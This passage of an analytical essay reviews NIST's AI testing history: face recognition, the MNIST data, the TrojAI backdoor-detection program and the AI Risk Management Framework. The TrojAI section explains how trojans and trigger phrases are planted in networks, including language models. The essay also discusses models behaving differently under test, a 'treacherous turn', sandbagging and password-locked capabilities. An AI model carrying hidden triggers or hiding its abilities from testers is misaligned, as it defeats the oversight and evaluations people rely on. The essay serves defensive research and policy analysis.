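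A second objection to the comparison is that a language model may recognize a standard test and behave differently during it, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the model may recognize the style of a test even when the questions are new to it. NIST's face testers had little reason to study this problem, but they did have experience with people who try to fool a system, since FATE includes tests of whether software can detect a photograph made to deceive it.

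The face program also weakens the common argument that government testing is too slow. Monthly results are fast enough for most model releases once a test exists, but new tests took longer. For the 2024 video evaluation, NIST published a first draft of the interface in January 2024, sent developers their final results that December, and planned the public report for mid-2025. In July 2025 it also closed its face and iris tests until September 8 to install new computers and data sets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. An evaluator of frontier models probably could not close for that long.

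NIST's own staff designed and ran these tests, with less help from outside laboratories than the speech program had needed. But they got no more practice at elicitation than NIST's other testers, because vendors had a strong incentive to submit their best work. In 2019 the staff ran each algorithm as submitted, without retraining or adapting it.

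## NIST's handwriting data and the move of benchmarks to universities

MNIST, short for "Modified NIST", is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that generations of students and researchers have used to try out machine learning methods. NIST collected the digits around 1990, and researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories rearranged them because they thought NIST had divided them badly. The critic who doubted that the face tests reveal much about language models also said that NIST had arguably botched this data.

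### Census workers and high school students

Census Bureau staff had been hearing for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s they asked NIST to help check such claims, as Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues recount in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (1992). NIST designed a form with boxes for handwritten digits and letters, and 2,100 of 3,400 permanent census field workers filled it in and returned it. Software cut the forms into images of single characters, and NIST released more than 300,000 of these images, with labels, as a training set. For the test set, 500 high school students in math and science classes filled in similar forms.

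In April 1992 NIST sent competing teams a disc with about 85,000 of the students' characters, unlabeled, and gave them two weeks to return their answers. Twenty-six organizations returned answers from more than 45 systems. About half of the systems read over 95% of the digits correctly. The best, from the company OCR Systems, misread 1.56%. A person who classified 10,000 of the same digits at about two per second got 1.57% wrong.

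NIST warned that separate digits are much easier to read than a real form, and told buyers not to choose a product based on these scores. It also listed the lack of supervision as a problem, because teams could have had people correct their systems' answers.

NIST's own image recognition group entered too. One of its systems misread 7.7% of the digits. After the meeting, the group cut this to 5.0% with a few simple changes. So some of NIST's testers had also built systems and knew how much a little engineering could change a score. That work is closer to elicitation than anything NIST's speech or translation testers did.

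### Why the test was harder than the practice

LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Laboratories reported in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many teams had error rates below 1% on census workers' digits they had set aside for checking, but did much worse on the test than they had expected. NIST then disclosed that different groups of people had written the two sets. The students who wrote the test digits crossed their sevens far more often than the census workers did, and Kodak cut its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding crossed sevens to its training data.

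Patrick Grother, later a lead author of NIST's face recognition reports, measured the mismatch. For *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases* (Grother, 1993), he trained the same recognizer on 450 writers from one group at a time and tested it on writers it had not seen. These are its error rates on digits:

| | Tested on census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
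| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The recognizer trained on students' handwriting did about equally well on both groups, while the one trained on census workers' handwriting made four times as many errors on the students' writing as on the census workers'.

Handwriting may not be the whole explanation. The older program NIST used to separate the census workers' characters often failed when characters touched or overlapped. It produced 9% fewer digits from the same number of forms than the newer program used for the students. If the missing digits were the messy ones, the training set was cleaner than the census workers' actual writing. For capital letters, a recognizer trained on either group did worse on the other group's writing, by similar amounts, so the students' capitals were different but not harder overall.

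### The remix

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories already had two data sets of its own, but they were no longer adequate. The first had 1,200 digits written by 12 friends of the researchers and was too easy. The second came from the Postal Service, which asked the group not to distribute it. It had only 2,007 test digits, so an error rate of 3% meant 60 mistakes, too few for a precise comparison. NIST's data set was much larger and open to everyone.

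The group objected to the split because its methods for limiting a model's flexibility assumed that the training and test data came from the same source. Researchers limit flexibility to suit the amount and complexity of the data, because a flexible model can fit its training data closely, including chance patterns that won't recur.

LeCun and his colleagues therefore put digits written by 250 of the students in a new training set and digits written by another 250 in a new test set, then added census workers' digits until each set had 60,000. No writer appeared in both. They shrank the images to 28 by 28 pixels and used only 10,000 of the test digits, half written by students and half by census workers. Their best system misread 0.7% of them. Christopher Burges, one of MNIST's creators, had been on the committee that organized NIST's competition.

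Researchers then tuned their systems on the same 10,000 digits for 25 years, and many came to doubt that the falling error rates meant much. The 50,000 unused test digits could have resolved this doubt, but they had disappeared. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt them from NIST's original images. A neural network of a 1990s design misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The best system they tried misread 0.24% and 0.32%. The official test therefore somewhat understated the error rates, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

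Yadav and Bottou credit the same pairing that NIST used to compare speech recognizers. Suppose one program misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and another misreads 170, and 160 of these mistakes are shared, leaving 40 that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. By their calculation, a researcher could make about 4,500 such comparisons on the same digits and still trust that the second program is better. After only 50 experiments, however, the first program's error rate would be uncertain by half a percentage point either way, more than the 0.3-point gap between the two programs.

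They conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than reusing a test set. NIST's results are consistent with this. Error rates are about a third higher on fresh digits than on a reused test set, whereas moving from census workers' handwriting to students' quadrupled the error rate, though for a different recognizer.

### Did NIST botch the data?

The case against NIST is that it trained systems on writing from one narrow group and tested them on writing from another, when it could have collected writing from both. The critic doubted that anyone could expect a recognizer to generalize from professional bureaucrats to teenagers, and noted that researchers had chosen MNIST instead. LeCun and colleagues were milder. They accepted that such a mismatch can happen in real use, but thought it prudent to guard against it.

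NIST had good reason to test systems on unfamiliar kinds of writers, since the Census Bureau needed to read forms from anyone. MNIST tests a system on new people, but they come from the same two groups as the people in its training data, census workers and students. Its single score can also hide a large difference between the groups. If a recognizer misreads 0.2% of the census workers' digits and 1.4% of the students', its MNIST error rate is 0.8%. In principle, researchers could have scored the groups separately, because *The MNIST Database*, a web page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists which half of the test digits came from which group. But Yadav and Bottou found that the page has the halves reversed.

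*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) used the recovered writer identities to assemble ZIP Codes, each from a single writer's digits. The best recognizer misread 0.8% of MNIST's digits but 3% of the ZIP Codes. Its ZIP Code error rate was close to zero for Vermont and 8% for part of the Los Angeles area. Similarly, *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that language models with "superhuman" scores on question-answering leaderboards often fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input.

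The defense is right about the test set. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude to the form was probably closer to the general public's than that of the census workers, who were writing for their employer. But the training set was poor, and NIST itself concluded that the digits in it were not varied enough. NIST also changed its software between the two collections, which made it hard to find the cause of the gap, and it investigated only after the teams had complained. According to *EMNIST* (2017), NIST later advised keeping the students' writing only for testing because it was harder, which makes the design sound more deliberate than it probably was.

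"Botched" is still too strong, because teams were free to train on their own data and NIST diagnosed the problem within months. Some participants suggested a better design, with one test on the same kind of writers as the training data and another on a different kind. Testers of a model's hacking ability could likewise report separate scores for networks like those the engineers tuned on and for unfamiliar ones.

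NIST and the Census Bureau held a second competition using images of census forms on paper and microfilm, which NIST described as a more "realistic task". NIST then published its whole handwriting collection, which contained forms from 3,600 writers and 810,000 character images, according to Grother's *NIST Special Database 19*. NIST called the collection "probably final", and MNIST became the standard test.

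### Benchmarks anyone could download

Unlike a NIST competition, MNIST had no deadline or workshop, and researchers only had to download it. LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website for several years, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). This kind of benchmark, a fixed data set with an agreed metric, gave researchers a common task, as DARPA's speech program had, but had no organizer.

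Universities and companies built the benchmarks that mattered most for the next generation of AI:

| Benchmark | Year | Main organizers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | Princeton, later Stanford | Millions of labeled photographs |
| GLUE | 2018 | New York University, University of Washington, DeepMind | Nine tasks in understanding English |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | The same three and Facebook | Eight harder tasks |
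| MMLU | 2020 | Berkeley and other universities | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| BIG-bench | 2022 | Google, with hundreds of outside contributors | More than 200 varied tasks |
| HELM | 2022 | Stanford | 30 language models on 42 sets of tasks |

ImageNet's creators took photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. In its 2012 competition, a neural network from the University of Toronto was allowed five guesses per photograph and missed the right label on about 15% of them, compared with 26% for the runner-up. That result started the shift to the kind of network that later transformed face recognition.

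Language benchmarks lost their usefulness faster. Models passed GLUE's estimate of human performance within about a year, so its makers built SuperGLUE. Both kept test answers private and scored submissions through a website, much like NIST's honor system. MMLU's creators published the answers with the questions, which made the test easy to use but also made it easy for developers to train on the answers, accidentally or deliberately.

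HELM was the university benchmark most like a NIST evaluation. The Stanford team ran all 30 models itself under the same conditions and reported measures such as calibration, robustness and bias alongside accuracy. NIST had been testing face recognition software in much the same way for years, but it ran no comparable test of general-purpose language models before 2023.

NIST did contribute to the main language-model benchmarks of 2018 to 2022, but its contribution was small and mostly indirect. One of GLUE's nine tasks, deciding whether one passage implies another, uses data from a series of earlier competitions, including a 2009 round at NIST's Text Analysis Conference. SuperGLUE kept the task. HELM's search tasks used relevance judgments from NIST's TREC.

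### Why NIST was absent

NIST's sponsors are probably the largest part of the explanation. DARPA could make common tasks the norm in the 1980s because it had "both the authority and the resources", as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts it. Speech groups that wanted DARPA's money took its tests. Google and OpenAI did not depend on DARPA grants, so no sponsor could make them take NIST's tests. The agencies that did pay NIST wanted other things, such as the foreign-language search systems in the MATERIAL program.

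Speed mattered too. A public benchmark lets researchers measure every small change immediately, an advantage that *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces to DARPA's speech tests. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), developers see benchmarks as cheap and quick enough to run throughout a model's development. A yearly round at NIST can't provide such frequent feedback. But slowness explains only part of NIST's absence, since its face recognition tests already produced monthly results.

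Data had also become cheap. MMLU's creators could collect practice exam questions from the internet, where a government laboratory had no special advantage.

Money and scoring skill were smaller obstacles. HELM's first round required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for the others, not counting staff. TREC's yearly budget was far larger. Marking multiple-choice answers is also much simpler than judging search results or translations, so NIST's staff could have run their own test like MMLU if asked.

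NIST stayed out of this work, however, and missed several years of practice with language models. The Stanford team learned how much a score can depend on the wording and format of a prompt, which is the starting point for elicitation. In 2023 that experience was concentrated in companies and universities. Even if NIST could not have hired from AI companies or safety organizations, it would still have found people at universities who had tested dozens of language models.

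## TrojAI: testing detectors of hidden behavior in neural networks

While universities and companies were building the main language benchmarks, NIST was training thousands of neural networks. With three partner laboratories, it planted hidden flaws in about half of them and tested whether other people's software could identify the flawed ones. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the work through its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program. The program began work in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues reported its findings in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

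### A stop sign with a yellow square

A network with a backdoor, or trojan, works normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker has chosen. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of software that reads road signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled as a speed limit sign. The trained network still recognizes ordinary stop signs, so it passes an accuracy test, but anyone can make it misread one by adding a yellow sticker. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example, in which a network trained to distinguish soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

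TrojAI assumed that the user had bought or downloaded a finished network and could not check its training data, but did have the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. A detector examined the network and returned a probability that it had a backdoor.

The contractors IARPA paid to build the detectors settled on two approaches. Weight analysis compares statistics of a network's weights with those of networks known to be clean or altered. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably flips the network's answer, such as a patch that makes the network read every stop sign as a speed limit sign. If it finds one, the network probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computing.

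### Making networks with known flaws

NIST's face testers got their ground truth from police and border records, but the TrojAI testers had to create their own. For the first rounds, they pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a trigger such as a red polygon to some of the pictures, and changed those pictures' labels. They then trained some networks on clean pictures and others on a mix of clean and altered ones.

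The testers often put polygons on other signs too and left those labels correct, so that the network had to learn the particular combination of polygon and sign. Otherwise, it might have learned that a polygon means "speed limit" on any sign, which would have made the test too easy.

The testers also had to make sure that detectors were finding backdoors rather than other flaws in the networks. A poorly trained network makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor. Even a well-trained one can misclassify an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered after training to fool it. The testers therefore required high accuracy and trained the networks to resist such inputs. False alarms remained a problem throughout, partly because clean networks also learn shortcuts. For example, a network that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them.

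Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in the published rounds, with 3.3 terabytes of weights. The testers had another 28,235 left over, either spares or models that had failed their checks. NIST released these extra models in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) and warned that some might be unfit for their stated purpose.

### Running and scoring the detectors

NIST published some of each round's models for the teams to train on and withheld the rest for testing. Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes and ran each one in a virtual machine with no network connection. If NIST had sent the test models to the teams, as it did with the handwriting test in 1992, people could have solved the problem by hand.

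Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the test models. In most rounds NIST kept a second secret set of models, the holdout, to check for this. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout.

The main score at first was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability p that a model has a backdoor, its score on that model is

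−ln(p) if the model has a backdoor, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

NIST averaged this over all the models, and lower scores were better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. The best first-round entry scored 0.225 on the holdout, and the next team's scored 0.281. NIST gave both a 95% margin of about 0.1, so the scores alone don't establish which was better. From the third round, the leaderboard also showed confidence intervals, according to Kulp-McDowall.

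Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% scores 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. In one round, a detector that could only answer 0 or 0.92 got the best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another detector from the same team was better at separating clean models from backdoored ones but scored 0.244.

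NIST therefore switched its main score to the area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three altered models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks eight of the nine altered-clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

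NIST's speaker recognition testers had scored calibration separately years earlier, but its TrojAI testers seem to have worked the problem out again for themselves. Like TREC's rankings, AUC doesn't show a buyer what score is too high.

### From traffic signs to language models

The program moved from images to text, then to game-playing agents, security software and large language models.

| Round | What the networks did | Models | AUC of a leading detector |
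|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Recognized traffic signs | 1,200 | 0.97 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text | 2,664 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Located objects in pictures | 432 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Crossed a simple game world without touching lava | 714 | 1.00 |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 24 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Followed written instructions | 147 | Below 0.6 |

The perfect score on language models in April 2024 is less impressive than it looks, because the testers had overtrained the altered models on fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies. A model trained many times on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". A detector from Purdue University exploited this by trying each item in the model's vocabulary as the start of a planted reply and checking whether the rest followed with suspiciously high probability.

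The test also used only 12 models. The testers later ran the four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 other models, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

For later language models, the testers kept the fixed trigger but varied the reply. One altered model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, often one related to the question. Detectors had no fixed reply to search for, and in the October 2024 round they did barely better than chance. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge.

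Detectors had trouble with unfamiliar networks long before that. NIST ran the detectors from three early rounds, all on image classifiers, on models from the other rounds, and most did much worse than in their own round. The detectors that a team including Purdue submitted in the last of the three also did well on models from the first and reasonably well on models from the second, but the team already had training models from those rounds. Models from a later round are a fairer test, and none of the team's second-round detectors did well on models from the third.

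NIST's staff then looked for the properties of a network that made detectors fail. In a September 2022 round, detectors were right about 76% of the time on networks that sorted pictures into fewer than 15 classes, and 87% of the time on the others. Other patterns were less consistent, such as accuracy: less accurate networks were harder to judge in one image round, but more accurate ones were harder in another. The staff estimated that the settings they could control in one round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analyzed about 300. NIST warned on its leaderboard page that scores applied only to the data set tested.

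In 2024 the program also tested ways of removing backdoors. Its score, called fidelity, rewards a method for disabling the trigger without damaging the network:

Fidelity = (drop in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate by 80%, from 95% to 19%, and keeps 90% of the network's accuracy, which falls from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method for image classifiers scored above 0.9. On the language-model leaderboard, the leading entry in late 2024 scored 0.52. No method could guarantee that a repaired network was clean.

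### A vocabulary for attacks

Other NIST staff began classifying attacks on machine learning with a draft in 2019. They wanted to create a common language for later standards and guides. Backdoors usually come from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. Evasion attacks change the network's input but not the network itself. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model.

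This was a small effort with a lot of outside help. Oprea and Vassilev's draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) had one author from ITL's Computer Security Division and one from Northeastern University. The next edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) added two authors from the company Robust Intelligence, and the current one (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) added one from the institute.

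A classification like this helps testers say exactly what they are testing. But it doesn't require anyone to run an attack, so TrojAI is much better evidence of practical skill.

### What the testers had practiced by 2023

About 13,800 of TrojAI's models, or 72%, belong to rounds dated before 2023. So NIST had staff who had trained thousands of networks, deliberately altered their behavior and checked that the alteration worked when the government turned to it. They had also written their own simple baseline detector. This work was much closer to AI engineering than scoring transcripts was, and some of it carries over directly. Extra training is one method of elicitation, and people who can train a backdoor into an open-weight model can also train it to attempt tasks it would otherwise refuse. TrojAI also prepared staff well for one part of the institute's later remit, looking for backdoors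 in foreign AI models.

The testers also had practice containing untrusted software. They cut off the detectors' network access, which is a basic precaution for testing an agent too, although TrojAI detectors came from registered teams and did not try to escape containment.

The program could start on large language models only after Meta released its open-weight LLaMA models in February 2023, and its first round on them was in April 2024. They account for 194 of the program's 19,264 models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters (individual weights). Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and agents built on language models among the areas the program did not cover.

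NIST did not do the testing alone either. The final report lists 11 people from NIST on the test teams and 25 from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. None of the three organizations is an AI company or AI safety organization, so NIST could have hired from all of them under the second version of the question.

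The detectors came from contractors such as Purdue and the research institute SRI. Trigger inversion is much like elicitation, since both involve searching for the input that makes a model do what it normally doesn't. NIST measured how well the contractors searched but did little of the searching itself. But again, many of the people with this skill worked at universities and contractors.

The testers made all the backdoors themselves, so the scores measure how well detectors find the kinds of backdoors the testers thought of. When the program's members tried their methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. That is mildly reassuring, but the detectors did poorly on unfamiliar networks, so it is hard to know how much they would have missed.

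The test teams also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people can stop it and badly once they can't. They trained game-playing agents under rewards that favored such a turn, but none of the agents developed it. This is weak evidence about frontier models because the agents and their worlds were so simple. The teams easily produced the behavior when they trained it in deliberately, which shows that good behavior under observation can be misleading.

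Nobody in TrojAI tried to measure the most a model could do. The testers used MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, to check that altered and repaired language models still worked, and did not try to raise the scores. A hacking test also has no planted answer to show whether a low score is the testers' own fault.

NIST's method could have helped with that problem. Its staff could have trained a model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contained a password. NIST would still have had to find engineers to try to recover the skill without knowing the password, but their results would have shown how far to trust them when they reported a low score for a real model.

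## The AI Risk Management Framework

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework that any organization could use to manage the risks of AI. This job was very different from testing face recognition or detecting backdoors. The law required the framework to include common definitions of properties such as safety and fairness, methods for assessing whether a system is trustworthy, and case studies.

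The same section of the code allows NIST to support research on benchmarks and safety assurance, and a 2022 amendment allows it to set up testbeds for finding the conditions that make AI systems fail. This work is optional, because the director "may" do it but "shall" work on the framework, for which Congress set a deadline.

### Drafting by public comment

Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of ITL, coordinated the framework's development. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, two drafts in 2022 and three workshops. NIST says more than 800 people joined the first day of one workshop. It released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reports that NIST meant the framework to apply to any AI technology in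 any sector.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST took several of the definitions from international standards. For example, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions".

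The practical part has four functions, which NIST divides into 72 subcategories:

| Function | What an organization does | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Writes policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its uses and the people it could affect | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, reduces risks and responds to failures | 13 |

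Each subcategory describes a result, usually in one or two sentences. Organizations can pick the ones that suit them, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each.

### What Measure covers

Measure has four parts. First, an organization chooses metrics for the risks it has identified, starting with the most significant, and records which risks it will not or cannot measure. Second, it evaluates the system for each trustworthiness characteristic and for the environmental impact of training and running it. Third, it tracks risks over time, including those nobody can measure yet, and gives users a way to report problems. Fourth, it asks users and experts in the field whether its measurements make sense where people use the system.

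Much of this matches what NIST's testers had learned. Under Measure 2.5, organizations document how far their results generalize beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. Generalization had been the problem with the handwriting data. Under Measure 2.13, they evaluate their own metrics, as NIST's translation group did with BLEU. Measure 2.3 calls for tests under conditions similar to real use.

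No subcategory of the framework names a metric, a test set, a sample size or a passing score. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear, because the right level depends on the use. Measure 1.3 calls for outside assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company can do all the testing itself.

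### Measure 2.6 and a pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. Under Measure 2.6, the chain has to show that the chatbot is safe, that the remaining risk is within the chain's tolerance, and that the chatbot can "fail safely" when a question goes beyond its knowledge.

The chain must first choose a metric, such as the share of answers that a pharmacist judges could seriously hurt someone who followed them. It could instead count dangerous conversations, or include the harm from refusing to answer an urgent question, and each choice would give a different number.

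Next, the pharmacy needs a test for the chatbot. Its staff could draw questions at random from those customers have asked its pharmacists, then add some about drugs too new for the chatbot to know. They must decide what counts as failing safely on questions about the new drugs, perhaps referring the customer to a pharmacist. They also need a rule for when two pharmacists disagree.

Finally, the chain has to set a threshold, the highest rate of dangerous answers it will tolerate. If the chatbot answers 300 randomly drawn questions and the pharmacists find nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 200,000 customer questions a year, that would be 2,000 dangerous answers. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the chain would need about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer. A rival that tolerates 1% could stop at 300, and both companies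 could say they had followed Measure 2.6.

NIST's statisticians could easily have explained that calculation to users, but choosing between 1% and 0.1% depends on what people would do without the chatbot and how much harm they will accept.

### Why NIST found AI risk hard to measure

NIST was frank about the gaps. It wrote that the field had no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and that organizations can oversimplify or game the measures they do have. It gave several other reasons why measurement is difficult:

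- A company that builds on another firm's model may use different risk metrics from the developer, who may not disclose its own.
- Results can change between an early stage of development and a later one, or between the laboratory and real use.
- Some systems are too opaque, or too poorly documented, for testers to tell why they fail.
- A system that replaces human work needs a human baseline, which is hard to establish because people and AI systems do tasks differently.

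An appendix adds that ground truth may not exist or be available, and that failures are harder to predict when large pre-trained models have emergent properties, meaning abilities or behaviors nobody planned. NIST's speech and face testers had mostly avoided these problems by choosing tasks with known answers. NIST also warned that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. A low score on a weak hacking test, for example, does not show that a model poses little hacking risk.

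### What the Berkeley researchers asked for

Some of the most detailed comments came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who were worried about general-purpose models. They sent their first letter (UC Berkeley, 2021) to Tabassi and Mark Przybocki, who had run NIST's translation metric contests. They warned that models such as GPT-3 could cause catastrophes, for instance if many critical services relied on one model and failed together. They also urged NIST to stay close to AI safety researchers. One signer, Anthony Barrett, offered on a web forum to discuss comments with others working on AI safety.

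The researchers wrote again about each draft. In April 2022, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, told NIST that the draft did not sufficiently address AI risks, especially systemic and societal ones. That September they sent UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), which was more favorable. Some of their requests made it into version 1.0:

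| Request | In version 1.0? |
|---|---|
| Treat a system's generality, or how widely people can apply it, as relevant to trustworthiness | Not among the seven characteristics |
| Give example risk thresholds | No |
| Bring back the concept paper's sentence on aligning "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" | No |
| Mention abuse and misuse of a model | Yes, in the passage on security |
| Have developers show that a system is safe before deployment | Yes, in Measure 2.6 |
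| Keep the advice to stop development when risks are catastrophic | Yes |

Others may have asked for the same changes, so the table doesn't show how much influence Berkeley had. Still, NIST seems to have been more willing to widen the range of risks that organizations should consider than to commit to numbers or to a view of where AI was heading. Version 1.0 covers misuse in a few words in parentheses and never mentions weapons.

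The researchers had also proposed a supplement for general-purpose AI in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022). They published their own in 2023 and updated it in 2025 (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). This Berkeley profile keeps NIST's subcategories and adds advice for the developers of the largest models. Under Measure 1.1, developers should use red teams, people who deliberately attack a model, to look for dangerous capabilities. Under Map 1.5, they should set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks. The 2025 version also expands on sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

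NIST's categories were flexible enough for frontier models, but people outside NIST worked out what to put in them. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the Berkeley team said voluntary guidance was not sufficient and called for mandatory standards with evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk. Berkeley published a separate profile for AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

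### The Generative AI Profile

An October 2023 executive order directed NIST to write guidelines on generative AI. NIST released its supplement to the framework, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), on July 26, 2024, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The profile lists twelve risks. The first is that a model could make it easier to get information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false. The rest are dangerous or hateful content, privacy, environmental impacts, bias, people's reliance on AI, misinformation, computer security, intellectual property, obscene content, and components from other suppliers. The profile suggests more than 200 actions, sorted by the framework's subcategories.

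NIST mostly borrowed the test methods in the profile. Red-teaming began in the military and in computer security, and AI companies were already using it on language models. The profile also recommends field tests and structured feedback from the public, which are closer to research on how people use products. NIST had not published its own test of whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

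NIST also looked to outside sources for evidence on how serious that danger was. A commenter on the forum post *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* complained that the draft profile played down the weapons risk from general-purpose models and quoted a report from RAND, a research institute. NIST still made a real change from version 1.0 by naming the risk, because it told developers that it considered weapons information part of their job.

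### Ordered revisions

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, but NIST kept the profile on its website. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. As of August 2026 NIST was still revising the framework, according to a notice on its web page *Executive Summary* (2023), which also contains an excerpt from the framework.

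The order affects little of version 1.0. Govern 3 covers diversity, equity and inclusion, but the words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the text. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, is the closest match to climate change. The Generative AI Profile contains more on misinformation. Removing these references would not supply any of the missing tests or thresholds, but the order shows that the White House can change which harms NIST's guidance covers.

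NIST has kept adding to the framework. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in May would require federal agencies to use the framework (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### A vocabulary or a set of tests?

On a favorable reading, NIST brought a divided field together and gave it common terms. Hundreds of people took part, and even demanding critics such as the Berkeley group adopted the framework's structure. The head of the AI company Moveworks told a House committee that the company follows many of the framework's recommendations, according to News From The States. NIST did this within two years and from inside ITL, which suggests that it could also have got companies and researchers to agree on what a dangerous-capability evaluation should cover.

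Wide use of the framework does not show that it makes AI safer. NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and set a deadline of 2028 for a formal review.

NIST could test some of the risks the framework covered, so it is too harsh as a general claim to say that NIST could only describe AI risks, not test them. It had measured demographic differences in face recognition in great detail, and TrojAI had tested detectors of one kind of security flaw. A framework for every use of AI also could not sensibly set the same metric or threshold for a pharmacy chatbot and a passport gate.

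For frontier models, though, the criticism is largely right. NIST's staff wrote in 2021 that they had not settled on a way to measure safety, and in 2023 they published a definition of safety but no test for it. They could have narrowed that gap by working through a few examples with real metrics and thresholds. Barrett and colleagues had already asked for sample thresholds. ITL later tried to put the framework into practice in a testing program called ARIA.

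AI safety researchers also commented on the drafts, telling NIST which risks it had missed and correcting its wording, without being hired or paid. But public comment could not provide NIST with engineers experienced in elicitation or biologists to write test tasks.

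## The 2023 assignment and NIST's staff, money and hiring

NIST had two years to write its risk framework. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, it got a longer list of work and nine months to do most of it. According to a timeline by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, NIST had until July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order, to do four things:

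- write a supplement to the framework for generative AI
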